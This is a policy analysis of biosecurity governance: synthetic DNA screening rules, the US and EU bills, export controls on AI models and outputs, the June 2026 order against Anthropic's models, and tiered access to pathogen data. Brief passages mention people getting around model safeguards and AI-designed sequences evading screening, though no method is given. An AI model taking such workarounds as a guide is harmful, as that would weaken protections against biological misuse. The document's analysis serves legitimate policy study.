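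Specialists mostly welcomed the policy but saw limits to it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of a story in Science, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but he found some key terms vague and worried that the 50-nucleotide threshold is too high. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

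Lowering the threshold would make screening harder. IFP explains that a short piece of DNA carries less information than a whole gene, which makes it harder to judge, and that up to five times as many companies make short pieces as make gene-length DNA. At least one free tool can already check pieces of 30 nucleotides with few false alarms, so the number of companies may be the larger obstacle.

Money is a more immediate problem. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubted that the money would arrive in time, given the amount of work involved. If NIST has verified no screeners when the requirement takes effect, no supplier can fully qualify, and the government would have to delay the rule or let scientists buy from suppliers that do not meet it.

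### Buyers and suppliers outside the policy

Investor-funded start-ups and amateurs can still buy DNA from any company. The policy encourages suppliers to apply the same checks to all orders but has no way to make them. Drug companies, universities and contract research firms place most orders for synthetic DNA, according to Mehta and Hopkins, so a large part of the market may involve no federal grant.

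Some of those orders will get screened anyway. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to use one system for everybody, and Esvelt hopes suppliers will do this. The 2024 framework had some of this effect abroad too. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. But a supplier that sells only to private customers has little to gain from certification.

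A supplier that screens its orders may lose business. It pays staff to investigate customers, delays some orders and turns others away, while a competitor that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver faster. A policy brief from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) describes market conditions that favor companies that do not carry the cost of screening. Screening benefits society as a whole, and a supplier would rarely suffer for a dangerous sale, because investigators would struggle to trace the DNA back to it. Gammack and other suppliers are therefore asking the government to regulate every supplier.

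Sources disagree about how much risk remains if most suppliers screen but a few do not. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* takes the common view that a single poorly regulated supplier can defeat the whole system. IFP argues that partial coverage can work well if a malicious buyer cannot tell which suppliers screen. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for recovering stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where LoJack was introduced, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars were protected.

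IFP and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande built a model of DNA synthesis screening in 2025. In the model, a buyer may be deterred before ordering. One who does order may pick a supplier that does not screen, get past one that does, or get caught. A buyer who is caught may give up, face the police or try again. A simplified version shows the effect of coverage. Let *c* be the share of suppliers that screen, *e* the share of dangerous orders that a screening supplier catches, and *q* the chance that a buyer who is caught never tries again. A buyer who picks suppliers at random eventually succeeds with probability (1 − *ce*) / (1 − *ce*(1 − *q*)).

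If screening suppliers catch 90% of dangerous orders and half of the buyers they catch never try again, raising coverage from 10% to 20% lowers a buyer's chance of eventually succeeding only from 95% to 90%. The chance falls to 71% at 50% coverage and 44% at 80%. Each additional supplier therefore matters more as coverage rises. IFP found roughly the same pattern, which is why it set a target of 80%. Reporting matters too, because if suppliers refuse bad orders but nobody follows them up, *q*, the share of caught buyers who never try again, is zero and a persistent buyer will always succeed in the end.

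These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has good data on how malicious buyers behave. The result also depends on buyers choosing suppliers at random. In June, IFP warned against publishing a list of the suppliers that screen, because it would reveal which ones do not. The November policy creates a version of this problem, since federally funded scientists have to know which suppliers are certified. A law binding every supplier would remove most of the problem within the United States, because a buyer would have to assume that any American company might be screening.

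Current coverage is probably far below the target. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a global map of more than 700 known suppliers, only a small fraction of which have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. IFP counts only about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, and many of the largest belong to the industry consortium.

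### Costs and the risk of regulatory capture

The usual objection to a mandate is that it would raise the price of DNA and slow research. The best cost figures are for customer checks. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs between $70 and $210. If the supplier repeated the check for every order, the human reviewer would add between 7% and 20% to the price and the AI-assisted check less than 2%. The actual increase should be lower, because a supplier does not need to repeat the full check for returning customers. A credential that several suppliers accept would reduce it further.

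The first of these figures helps explain why suppliers skip the check today, and the second suggests that a mandate need not be very expensive. But checks also take time and effort from customers. A question about a laboratory's affiliation could delay a graduate student's order by a week, and a new company with no publications may have to provide much more evidence than an established university. Esvelt also expects the November policy to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

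A British estimate suggests that the benefits would still outweigh the costs. According to IFP, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and RAND Europe calculated that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. They estimated the net benefit at £150 million a year over 20 years, counting the economic damage, deaths and illness that screening would avoid by preventing pandemics. If both figures use the same basis, they imply costs of about £60 million a year and benefits of about £210 million.

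The benefits could therefore be considerably overestimated and still exceed the costs. But they depend on how likely a pandemic from synthetic DNA is and what share of attempts screening would stop, and there is no record from which to calculate either. IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. The estimate also covers only Britain, which would suffer from a pandemic that started anywhere, but a British mandate would do little about orders placed with suppliers elsewhere. The United States has a much bigger market, so its costs would be higher and its rules would cover more of the world's orders. The ratio of £3.50 to £1 is a reason to take a mandate seriously, but it is not an estimate of the American return.

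Regulatory capture is a subtler objection. Large suppliers already have screening staff and software, so a mandate would cost them little, while a small competitor would have to build or buy the same system. Mehta and Hopkins, who support mandatory screening, acknowledge that it could entrench the companies that now dominate the market. Large suppliers' requests for regulation do not remove this concern.

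*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI), takes the opposite view, that uniform standards support innovation and prevent capture. If the rules are public and the same for everybody, a new company can meet them with free software or hire a screening firm. Mehta and Hopkins want NIST's standards to be public for this reason, and want more firms to compete to sell screening services. They also warn that requiring outside screening before there are enough of these firms could shrink the market.

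This mostly answers the objection about cost, but regulatory capture can also occur in deciding which sequences count as dangerous. A voluntary consortium of suppliers, tool developers, scientists and policymakers has already categorized more than 1.1 million sequences and offers the result as a standard for regulators to adopt. Its members know the subject better than most officials, and governments have failed for nearly two decades to write a detailed standard themselves. But members' dues pay for part of the work, so a regulator that adopted the list unchanged would be relying on the companies it regulates. Having NIST maintain the list, as the November policy requires, is a reasonable protection if NIST has the staff to challenge the consortium's decisions.

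### The open letter and the two bills

On June 3, 2026, life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published a letter asking for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces the text. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped organize the letter, and FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists among the signers Nobel laureates, leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

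The signers wanted Congress to act in the current session. They argued that records deter misuse because people know investigators could trace an order, and suggested that states consider requirements based on existing standards to avoid conflicting laws. The suppliers' support is the most informative because they would have to do the work. A screening mandate is easy for AI companies to support because, as ChinaTalk notes, it mainly burdens DNA suppliers and places little burden on AI development.

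The main Senate bill is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced on January 29, 2026. It would require every supplier that sells to customers in the United States to screen both orders and customers, with audits and adversarial testing to check compliance, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Commerce would decide which sequences are of concern after consulting agencies, industry and researchers. Penalties could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organization, according to the bill text quoted in Fleetwood's critical blog post, *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*. The bill would also set up a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools.

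ChinaTalk describes a House bill from Representatives Pfluger and Houlahan, probably the bipartisan H.R. 10197, as narrower than the Senate's. Neither bill has become law. NTI sees strengths in both and wants their sponsors to merge them. NTI's preferred version would cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whether the customer is American or foreign. Commerce would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screeners against AI-designed sequences as well as natural ones.

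NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. That is realistic, but it means the current session, in which the letter's signers hoped for a mandate, will probably end without one. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

S. 3741 is an extension by statute because it would add enforcement power to checks that many suppliers already run. Christine Wormuth of NTI similarly said in June that a mandate would "build on what already works". H.R. 10197 is probably also an extension by statute, since it covers the same practice and appears less ambitious.

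Senators wrote S. 3741 nine months before the November policy, so they now have to decide how the two would work together. The simplest solution would be to accept certification under the policy as proof of compliance with the law. If Commerce wrote a separate standard, a supplier could face two sets of tests for the same order. A law would also be harder to undo than the policy.

States may act first. California has had a law on gene synthesis purchases by its public universities since 2022, and Assembly Bill 1864, introduced in February 2026, would put screening duties on suppliers. New York legislators have a bill too. Gammack welcomes California's effort but thinks a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. One large state could still influence national practice, because a supplier that builds a screening system for California might well use it everywhere.

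### Judging a sequence by what it does

Most screening software looks for similarity to known pathogens and toxins. AI-designed sequences can weaken these checks because they may be just as harmful without resembling anything in the database. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicts that list-based checks will therefore become less effective over time. It recommends a standardized system that uses AI to look for dangerous sequences beyond the official lists.

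Policymakers' main answer is to base the standard on function. A function-based screener uses biological AI models to predict the structure of the protein a sequence encodes and, from that structure, what the protein might do. The supplier then checks whether the sequence could do something dangerous, regardless of which organism it resembles. HHS encouraged suppliers to move toward function-based screening in its 2023 guidance, and OSTP scheduled a version of it for October 2026.

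The idea is sound but difficult to put into law. A supplier can prove that it compared an order with a list, but it cannot easily prove that it looked hard enough for a dangerous function, especially if scientists disagree about what the protein does. Many useful proteins also interact with the immune system or with human cells, so a cautious screener could flag many legitimate drugs. Suppliers faced this problem in October 2026, when they had a date for the new standard but no guidance on how to meet it. The November policy addresses this by making NIST responsible for the list and the algorithm, so a supplier that uses a verified screener knows it has done what the government asked.

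Screeners also need regular testing. NIST can give each one a set of dangerous and harmless sequences and measure how many it classifies correctly. It can update the set as AI models improve and withdraw verification from tools that fall behind. Mehta and Hopkins warn that without validated ways to measure performance, a mandate could become a paperwork exercise that adds little security. The policy comes up for review only every four years, a long time in this field, so most of the updating will have to happen through NIST's tests.

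IFP nevertheless puts AI-enabled evasion below more basic problems. Developers have updated their screening tools since researchers first demonstrated the weakness, and better software has limited value while some suppliers do not screen at all. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) were less comfortable in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio in November, the day after the White House released its policy. They said that more capable AI agents may have made many current screening procedures inadequate without further fixes, and that checks on gene-length DNA are no longer enough by themselves because scientists have become better at assembling short pieces. They remain optimistic, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough. This is a good argument for a statute that requires screening but leaves the technical standard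 to regulators, who can change it more quickly.

### Proposals in other countries

The European Union may get a binding rule before the United States does. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. Member states would audit suppliers based on risk, and a company that broke the rules could pay up to 5% of its annual global revenue, according to Mehta and Hopkins. They expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027.

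The EU proposal avoids the American coverage gap because its duty applies to a business whoever its customers are. The maximum penalty for a large supplier would also be much higher than under S. 3741. A company with $100 million in annual revenue could owe up to $5 million in Europe, compared with $750,000 for a violation in the United States. But 27 national governments would have to enforce the rules, and some may have few people who can audit a screening system. Although the proposal is part of a broader biotechnology law, it is closer to a new regime than the American bills are, because the EU has had no binding screening duties before.

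Britain has moved more slowly. Under its October 2024 guidance, which covers both suppliers and users of synthetic DNA, suppliers should check sequences and customers and investigate riskier orders more closely. The guidance is voluntary, and the government has not backed it with a funding condition like the American one. IFP reports that ministers made mandatory screening a priority in 2025. Britain is therefore roughly where the United States was in 2023, though it can learn from the American experience.

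Screening requirements can stall when they are part of a larger bill. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would require screening and leave the details to a regulator, but a dispute over genetically modified organisms has stalled the bill. The screening provisions do not appear to be the problem. Supporters of a separate American bill can reasonably cite this example, although S. 3741 has also stalled.

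China matters most among the countries without a mandate, because it has about a third of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA, compared with a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU. Two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the industry consortium and say they follow its standards. ChinaTalk recommends that the US and Chinese governments discuss screening in their talks on AI, because screening would require little of either side and is easier to verify than most promises about AI models.

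American law could influence Chinese suppliers without such an agreement. Buyers in the United States account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a rule covering everyone who sells to American buyers could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers. That estimate does not apply to the November policy, which lets uncertified foreign suppliers sell to any American buyer who has no federal grant.

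## Extending pathogen and export controls to data, software and model weights

Two older bodies of American law are stricter than the DNA screening policy because they also bind people who take no federal money. The select agent rules control who may hold certain pathogens and toxins. Export controls restrict what people may send abroad or share with foreigners, and they look easier to extend to AI because they already cover some information as well as goods. In June 2026 the government used export controls against a general-purpose model, and the company had to shut it off for everyone.

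### How the select agent program works

Congress gave the program its present form in 2002, the year after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators. Under the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, HHS lists agents and toxins that could severely threaten public health, and the Agriculture Department lists those that could threaten animals and plants. Both departments must review their lists at least every two years.

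The register of laboratories and staff listed 234 organizations and 8,516 people in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FBI checks everyone who applies for access, and the law bars some people, including fugitives and anyone convicted of a serious crime. Each laboratory must write security, safety and emergency plans, which the program reviews, and inspectors can arrive without notice. Certain experiments, such as making an agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, need separate federal approval.

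Someone who knowingly possesses a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years, and someone in a barred group for up to ten. The statute also allows civil fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, before adjustment for inflation.

Pathogen controls work because pathogens are physical. Staff can lock them in a freezer, count the vials and record each transfer. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

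### Whether a file can be a biological agent

The departments have broad room to extend their lists, and an entry need not be a natural species. The statute uses the definition of a biological agent in the criminal law on biological weapons. That definition covers microorganisms and infectious substances that can cause death or disease, as well as their components, whether natural, engineered or synthesized. HHS therefore regulates DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, even if nobody has made the virus yet. In 2021 it also listed certain laboratory-made hybrids of the viruses that caused COVID-19 and the 2003 SARS outbreak.

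But these are all molecules, whereas a sequence file only describes a molecule, and a model is a set of numbers that can generate such descriptions. Calling either one a component of a microorganism would be a stretch, and since *Loper Bright* courts don't have to defer to a department that reads the law that way. HHS could, with less legal risk, require registered laboratories to protect their sensitive files, because their security plans must already cover information. This would extend the rules under existing powers, but it would miss any group that works only on computers and holds no listed agent.

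To go further, Congress would have to amend the statute to cover information. Public databases already hold the genomes of many listed agents, so simply adding the word "data" to a ban on unregistered possession would criminalize scientists who have downloaded those genomes. Models would be even harder to list, because a model isn't tied to one agent and most of its output is harmless.

The program may be more useful as a template. *Catching Bugs*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites it as a precedent for licensing AI during development, since a model, like a pathogen, may be dangerous before release. The study also warns against checklist-based rules, which, like list-based DNA screening, can miss a newly designed organism.

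### What export law covers

Most civilian exports fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under a 2018 statute. *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk* notes that the control list already includes pathogens, their genetic material and the technology for developing or producing them. BIS requires a license for some items for every destination, and for others only outside the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate their controls on chemical and biological items (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

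"Technology" in these rules means information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as a company's confidential method for producing Nipah virus. The company would export the method by emailing it abroad. If it showed the method to an Indian scientist in its Boston office, the law would also treat this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The deemed export rule applies to foreign nationals who are not permanent residents of the United States.

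The regulations do not apply to published information, meaning information that anyone can obtain and share without restriction, so a journal article on Nipah virus can be sent to any country. A similar exclusion covers fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. The State Department's separate rules on military technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), cover biological agents designed or modified for military use. ITAR also exempts public information, but only if it was released through particular channels.

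Information that is neither published nor on the list can still fall under "catch-all" controls. These have prohibited exports of any American item, including software, when the exporter knows that it will help someone develop weapons. CSET argued that they already make it difficult to use American AI systems for weapons development. But the controls depend on what the exporter knows, and a company that serves millions of anonymous users rarely knows what any of them intends.

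BIS can also add to its list without Congress. In January 2025 it imposed license requirements on certain advanced laboratory instruments and the technology for making them, citing the risk of biological weapons among its reasons, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The instruments include machines that measure large numbers of cells in great detail. Part of BIS's concern was that the instruments generate data suitable for training biological AI models, and BIS could control the machines much more easily than the data.

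### Weights and outputs

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added an entry to the control list for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed the entry on weights.

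Biological models lost little protection as a result. The law firm Perkins Coie noted that the entry never covered open-weight models. The threshold was also far too high for biological models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training ESM3, a leading protein design model, took about 10²⁴ operations, roughly a hundredth of the rule's threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order had set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the export rule had no equivalent.

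Once a developer posts weights for anyone to download, the weights probably count as published, which puts them outside the export regulations. The Commerce Department has made exceptions for published material before. It still controls some published encryption software unless the publisher meets certain conditions, and it controls files posted online that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun. A file that a DNA synthesizer could turn into a controlled virus is fairly close to the gun file. A biological model is less similar because its possible outputs are far more varied. A new exception would affect only future releases, and it might face a First Amendment challenge, since a federal appeals court applied the amendment to computer source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

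Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's answer can be controlled information just as a blueprint can, because the definitions depend on content and not on who or what produced it. The Law Reform Institute, a legal non-profit, asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several kinds of military equipment. Every model produced information that probably fell under ITAR in at least one category, though nobody tested the answers by building anything.

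The exclusion for published information may not cover a model's answers. A model can combine scattered public facts into something that appears in no single source, and it gives the result to one user rather than publishing it. If the exclusion does not apply, the exporter is most plausibly the company that runs the model. Because civil liability is strict, the company could owe a penalty even if a user tricked the model into answering.

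If a company runs a biological model on its own servers and a foreign customer asks for a new version of a protein from a listed virus, the answer could be controlled technology. If the customer asks for something unrelated to any listed agent, the answer would not help produce a controlled item, and only the catch-all rules could apply. To tell these cases apart, the company would have to classify the answer, check whether it had already been published and find out the customer's nationality. Just Security notes that the classification alone can take an expert hours. Asking whether an answer is a controlled export barely makes sense for open weights, because someone who runs a downloaded model at home receives the answer from their own computer.

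| What someone holds or shares | Select agent rules | US export controls |
|---|---|---|
| A listed virus, or DNA that can produce it | Covered | License, depending on destination |
| An unpublished method for producing it | Not covered | Controlled technology |
| Its published genome | Not covered | Excluded |
| A private design for an unlisted virus | Not covered | Catch-all rules only |
| Closed model weights | Not covered | No list entry; catch-all rules or an order to the company |
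| Open model weights | Not covered | Probably excluded as published |

### The order against Anthropic

The order to the company in the table was issued on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the order in a letter.

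The government was concerned about cybersecurity, not biology. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the company that had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security noted that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and a regulation on military intelligence.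 The regulation fits the order poorly, which covered every foreign national, because it concerns only users from a few countries such as Russia and China.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A customer gets answers from the model but never sees its weights or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone does not release technology, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government's best reply is that someone can distill a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because people can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat sharing the program as a deemed export.

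A legal technology company sued on June 23. Soon afterward, the government let selected American organizations use Mythos, with an express allowance for their foreign employees, quoted by Tech Policy Press. It lifted the controls entirely on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on standards for releasing future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

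The same kind of letter could presumably stop a model that gave dangerous help with biology. The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, but Anthropic's servers were an effective chokepoint, since both models became unavailable within hours. The bigger weakness is the lack of any standard. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so a biology company could not learn from it what to test for or what result would be unacceptable. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process if officials are going to switch models on and off. Anthropic also says that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process.

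BIS has since extended its controls on remote access, but only for chips. Its November rule restricts data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a significant exception to the bureau's earlier view of cloud services. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House in January and would give the bureau clearer authority over remote access. A court may therefore ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had that authority.

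### When export rules get in the way of safety tests

Six months before the Anthropic order, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) warned in Lawfare that the rules could hinder the people who check whether models are dangerous. To test a model for biological risk, evaluators ask it for the kind of information that export law controls. They write questions about weapons, try to get past the safeguards and record the model's answers. Many of the best evaluators are foreign. If an American evaluator sends the results to a British colleague in California, that may be a deemed export to Britain.

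A company then has three choices. It can apply for a license, which may take a month or more when it has only weeks to finish testing. It can use only Americans and lose some of the best experts, or it can go ahead without a license and risk prosecution. In October 2025, OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorization.

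The problem is probably narrower than it sounds. Under the Commerce rules, companies can share many kinds of biological technology with nationals of Australia Group countries without a license, which covers most British, Canadian and European experts. The harder cases are specialists from other countries and anything under ITAR, whose exemptions for close allies exclude biological agents. The Commerce and State Departments can also issue authorizations that last several years, so a company that plans ahead need not apply before every test. Bloomfield and colleagues do not cite any case of the government punishing an evaluator.

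Another rule creates doubt even for an all-American team, because it forbids Americans to do anything they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons anywhere. Bloomfield and colleagues think testing a model in good faith does not break this rule, but BIS has never said so, and a cautious lawyer might tell researchers not to ask the most revealing questions.

One proposal would make two changes, both within the agencies' existing powers. First, the agencies would issue guidance confirming that genuine evaluations are lawful and promising faster licensing decisions. Second, they would create exceptions for approved organizations that work with people from low-risk countries, screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. Export law would still give companies a reason to test their models, since a developer could be liable if its model gives controlled information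 to foreign users.

Neither agency appears to have adopted these repairs by early December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security has warned that it may blacklist foreign parties that train models for Chinese companies if those models could support weapons programs, but that does not help an evaluator in California. The Anthropic order then showed the problem in practice. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control covering a company's foreign employees may lock out some of the researchers it needs to fix the fault.

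### Tiers for new pathogen data

If finished models are hard to control, governments could restrict some of the data used to train them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which would apply only to newly created data. As evidence for restricting data, the paper cites ESM3 and Evo 2, which both did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left viral data out of training.

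| Level | Main data covered | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Managed accounts, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Measurements of traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity and a hardware key |
| 3 | Measurements of traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
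| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than natural strains, from families that could cause human pandemics | Advance screening of users, in a secure environment |

In the secure environments, scientists bring their code to the data and cannot take the data away. Staff check results before releasing them, and a model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside. Health researchers already analyze patient records this way in England and the United States. Nobody has shown that this approach works for training large AI models, which would need far more computing power than these environments usually have.

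A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would write the classification rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying cases itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

Much of this design responds to complaints about older research oversight. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and applicants have little chance of appeal. Under rules on dual-use research, scientists have had to judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", and their judgments differ. Most rules also bind only those who take federal money, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to make the new rules apply to everyone. That would be a new regime by the definitions used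 here, although they suggest that NIH could start with an interim version for its own grant holders, as it did with genetic engineering in the 1970s.

The draft levels repeat one of the faults they are meant to fix. Each restricted level covers data "reasonably anticipated" to let an AI system learn something dangerous, which is harder to predict than the outcome of an experiment. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the Board would have to replace this wording with specific virus families, data types and quantities, and they present the levels as hypotheses that still need testing.

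The burden on open science would depend mostly on level 1. Levels 3 and 4 concern specialized measurements that few laboratories produce, but level 1 covers new genome sequences from a wide range of viruses, including ones that infect only crops. Public health laboratories routinely share such sequences. The proposal would lift restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but the first genomes of a new virus arrive before anyone knows how significant the outbreak will be. In early 2020, vaccine developers began work within days of seeing the first published genome of the COVID-19 virus. Even a short wait for an account would have been a harmful delay. A sensible Board might therefore exempt ordinary sequences and begin restrictions at level 2.

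Data that is already public limits what the plan can achieve. Developers can train on the viral genomes in open databases whatever the Board decides, and some models predict how well a virus will grow or spread from sequences alone. If models can learn most of what matters from these sequences, restricting new measurements will add little. If they need laboratory measurements, as Bloomfield and colleagues expect, the plan could be quite effective, because such data is expensive to produce and much of it does not exist yet. The plan also avoids Dean Ball's objection that a government would have to scrub the internet. It would make open models safer to release, since users would find it harder to obtain and add back the data a developer had left out. But a laboratory in a country without such rules could still publish its results.

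### What listing models in Europe would do

The EU's export law, Regulation 2021/821, covers some biotechnology, but Qureshi and colleagues note that it does not list biological AI models, either as weights or as software. They suggest adding these models to the list to complement the EU's AI Act.

If the weights of closed biological models were listed, a European company would need permission to send them outside the Union. National authorities would see who was buying and could block sales to suspicious customers. They can already stop an export of unlisted software if they tell the company that the software may be intended for biological weapons, but they have to know about the deal first.

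Adding models to the EU's export control list would not stop a dangerous user inside the EU, as Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge. It would probably miss open weights too, because the European list, like the American one, generally exempts software and technology in the public domain. For example, the smallest version of ESM3 is free to download, while users can reach the two larger ones only through the developer's servers. The developer is American, so EU export law would not have governed the original release either. Listing would therefore help most with closed models that European companies build and sell abroad. For biological items, the EU and the United States both largely follow the Australia Group's common lists, so an entry agreed there would cover many more developers. However, the group decides by consensus, so all its members would first have to agree on a definition of a dangerous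 model.

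## Extending AI law to biological models

Unlike export controls, the EU's AI Act applies to models offered in the EU, wherever their developers are based. It puts binding duties on developers of the most powerful models, including a duty to address the risk that their models help with biological weapons. But these duties apply only to models that count as "general-purpose", so they may not cover biological design models.

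### How the AI Act classifies models

The Act has two levels of duty. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep documentation, share information with regulators and comply with copyright law. If the model also carries "systemic risk", the developer must evaluate it and reduce its risks, for example by restricting who can use it. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) points out that only a general-purpose model can legally count as carrying systemic risk.

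The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other systems. It doesn't specify how much generality is significant, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a working test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The threshold was partly a matter of choice, as an earlier working paper had suggested 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

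A general-purpose model can then qualify as a systemic risk in several ways. The Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Below that, a model still qualifies if technical evaluation shows "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act. One criterion is the type of data a model takes in and produces, and the annex gives biological sequences as an example.

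According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. For the models its law covers, the EU has therefore closed the authority gap that remains in the United States.

A duty gap remains even for those models. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can comply and lists biological attacks and accidents among the systemic risks. But GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that developers have considerable discretion over how they test for biological risk and what they tell the Office. Their methods and baselines differ, so officials can't easily tell whether one model is riskier than another. Most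 evaluations also cover the version that everybody can use, while developers less consistently address trusted access programs, in which approved customers may get a version with fewer safeguards. GovAI recommends that developers evaluate these programs too, report results in a standard format and decide in advance how they will respond when a model crosses a given threshold. The Office could achieve some of this through new guidance or a revised Code, without new legislation.

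### Whether a protein model is general-purpose

ESM3, the protein design model discussed earlier under export law, is the usual test case. A user gives it part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, has made versions with up to 98 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The smallest version, which has 1.4 billion, is open.

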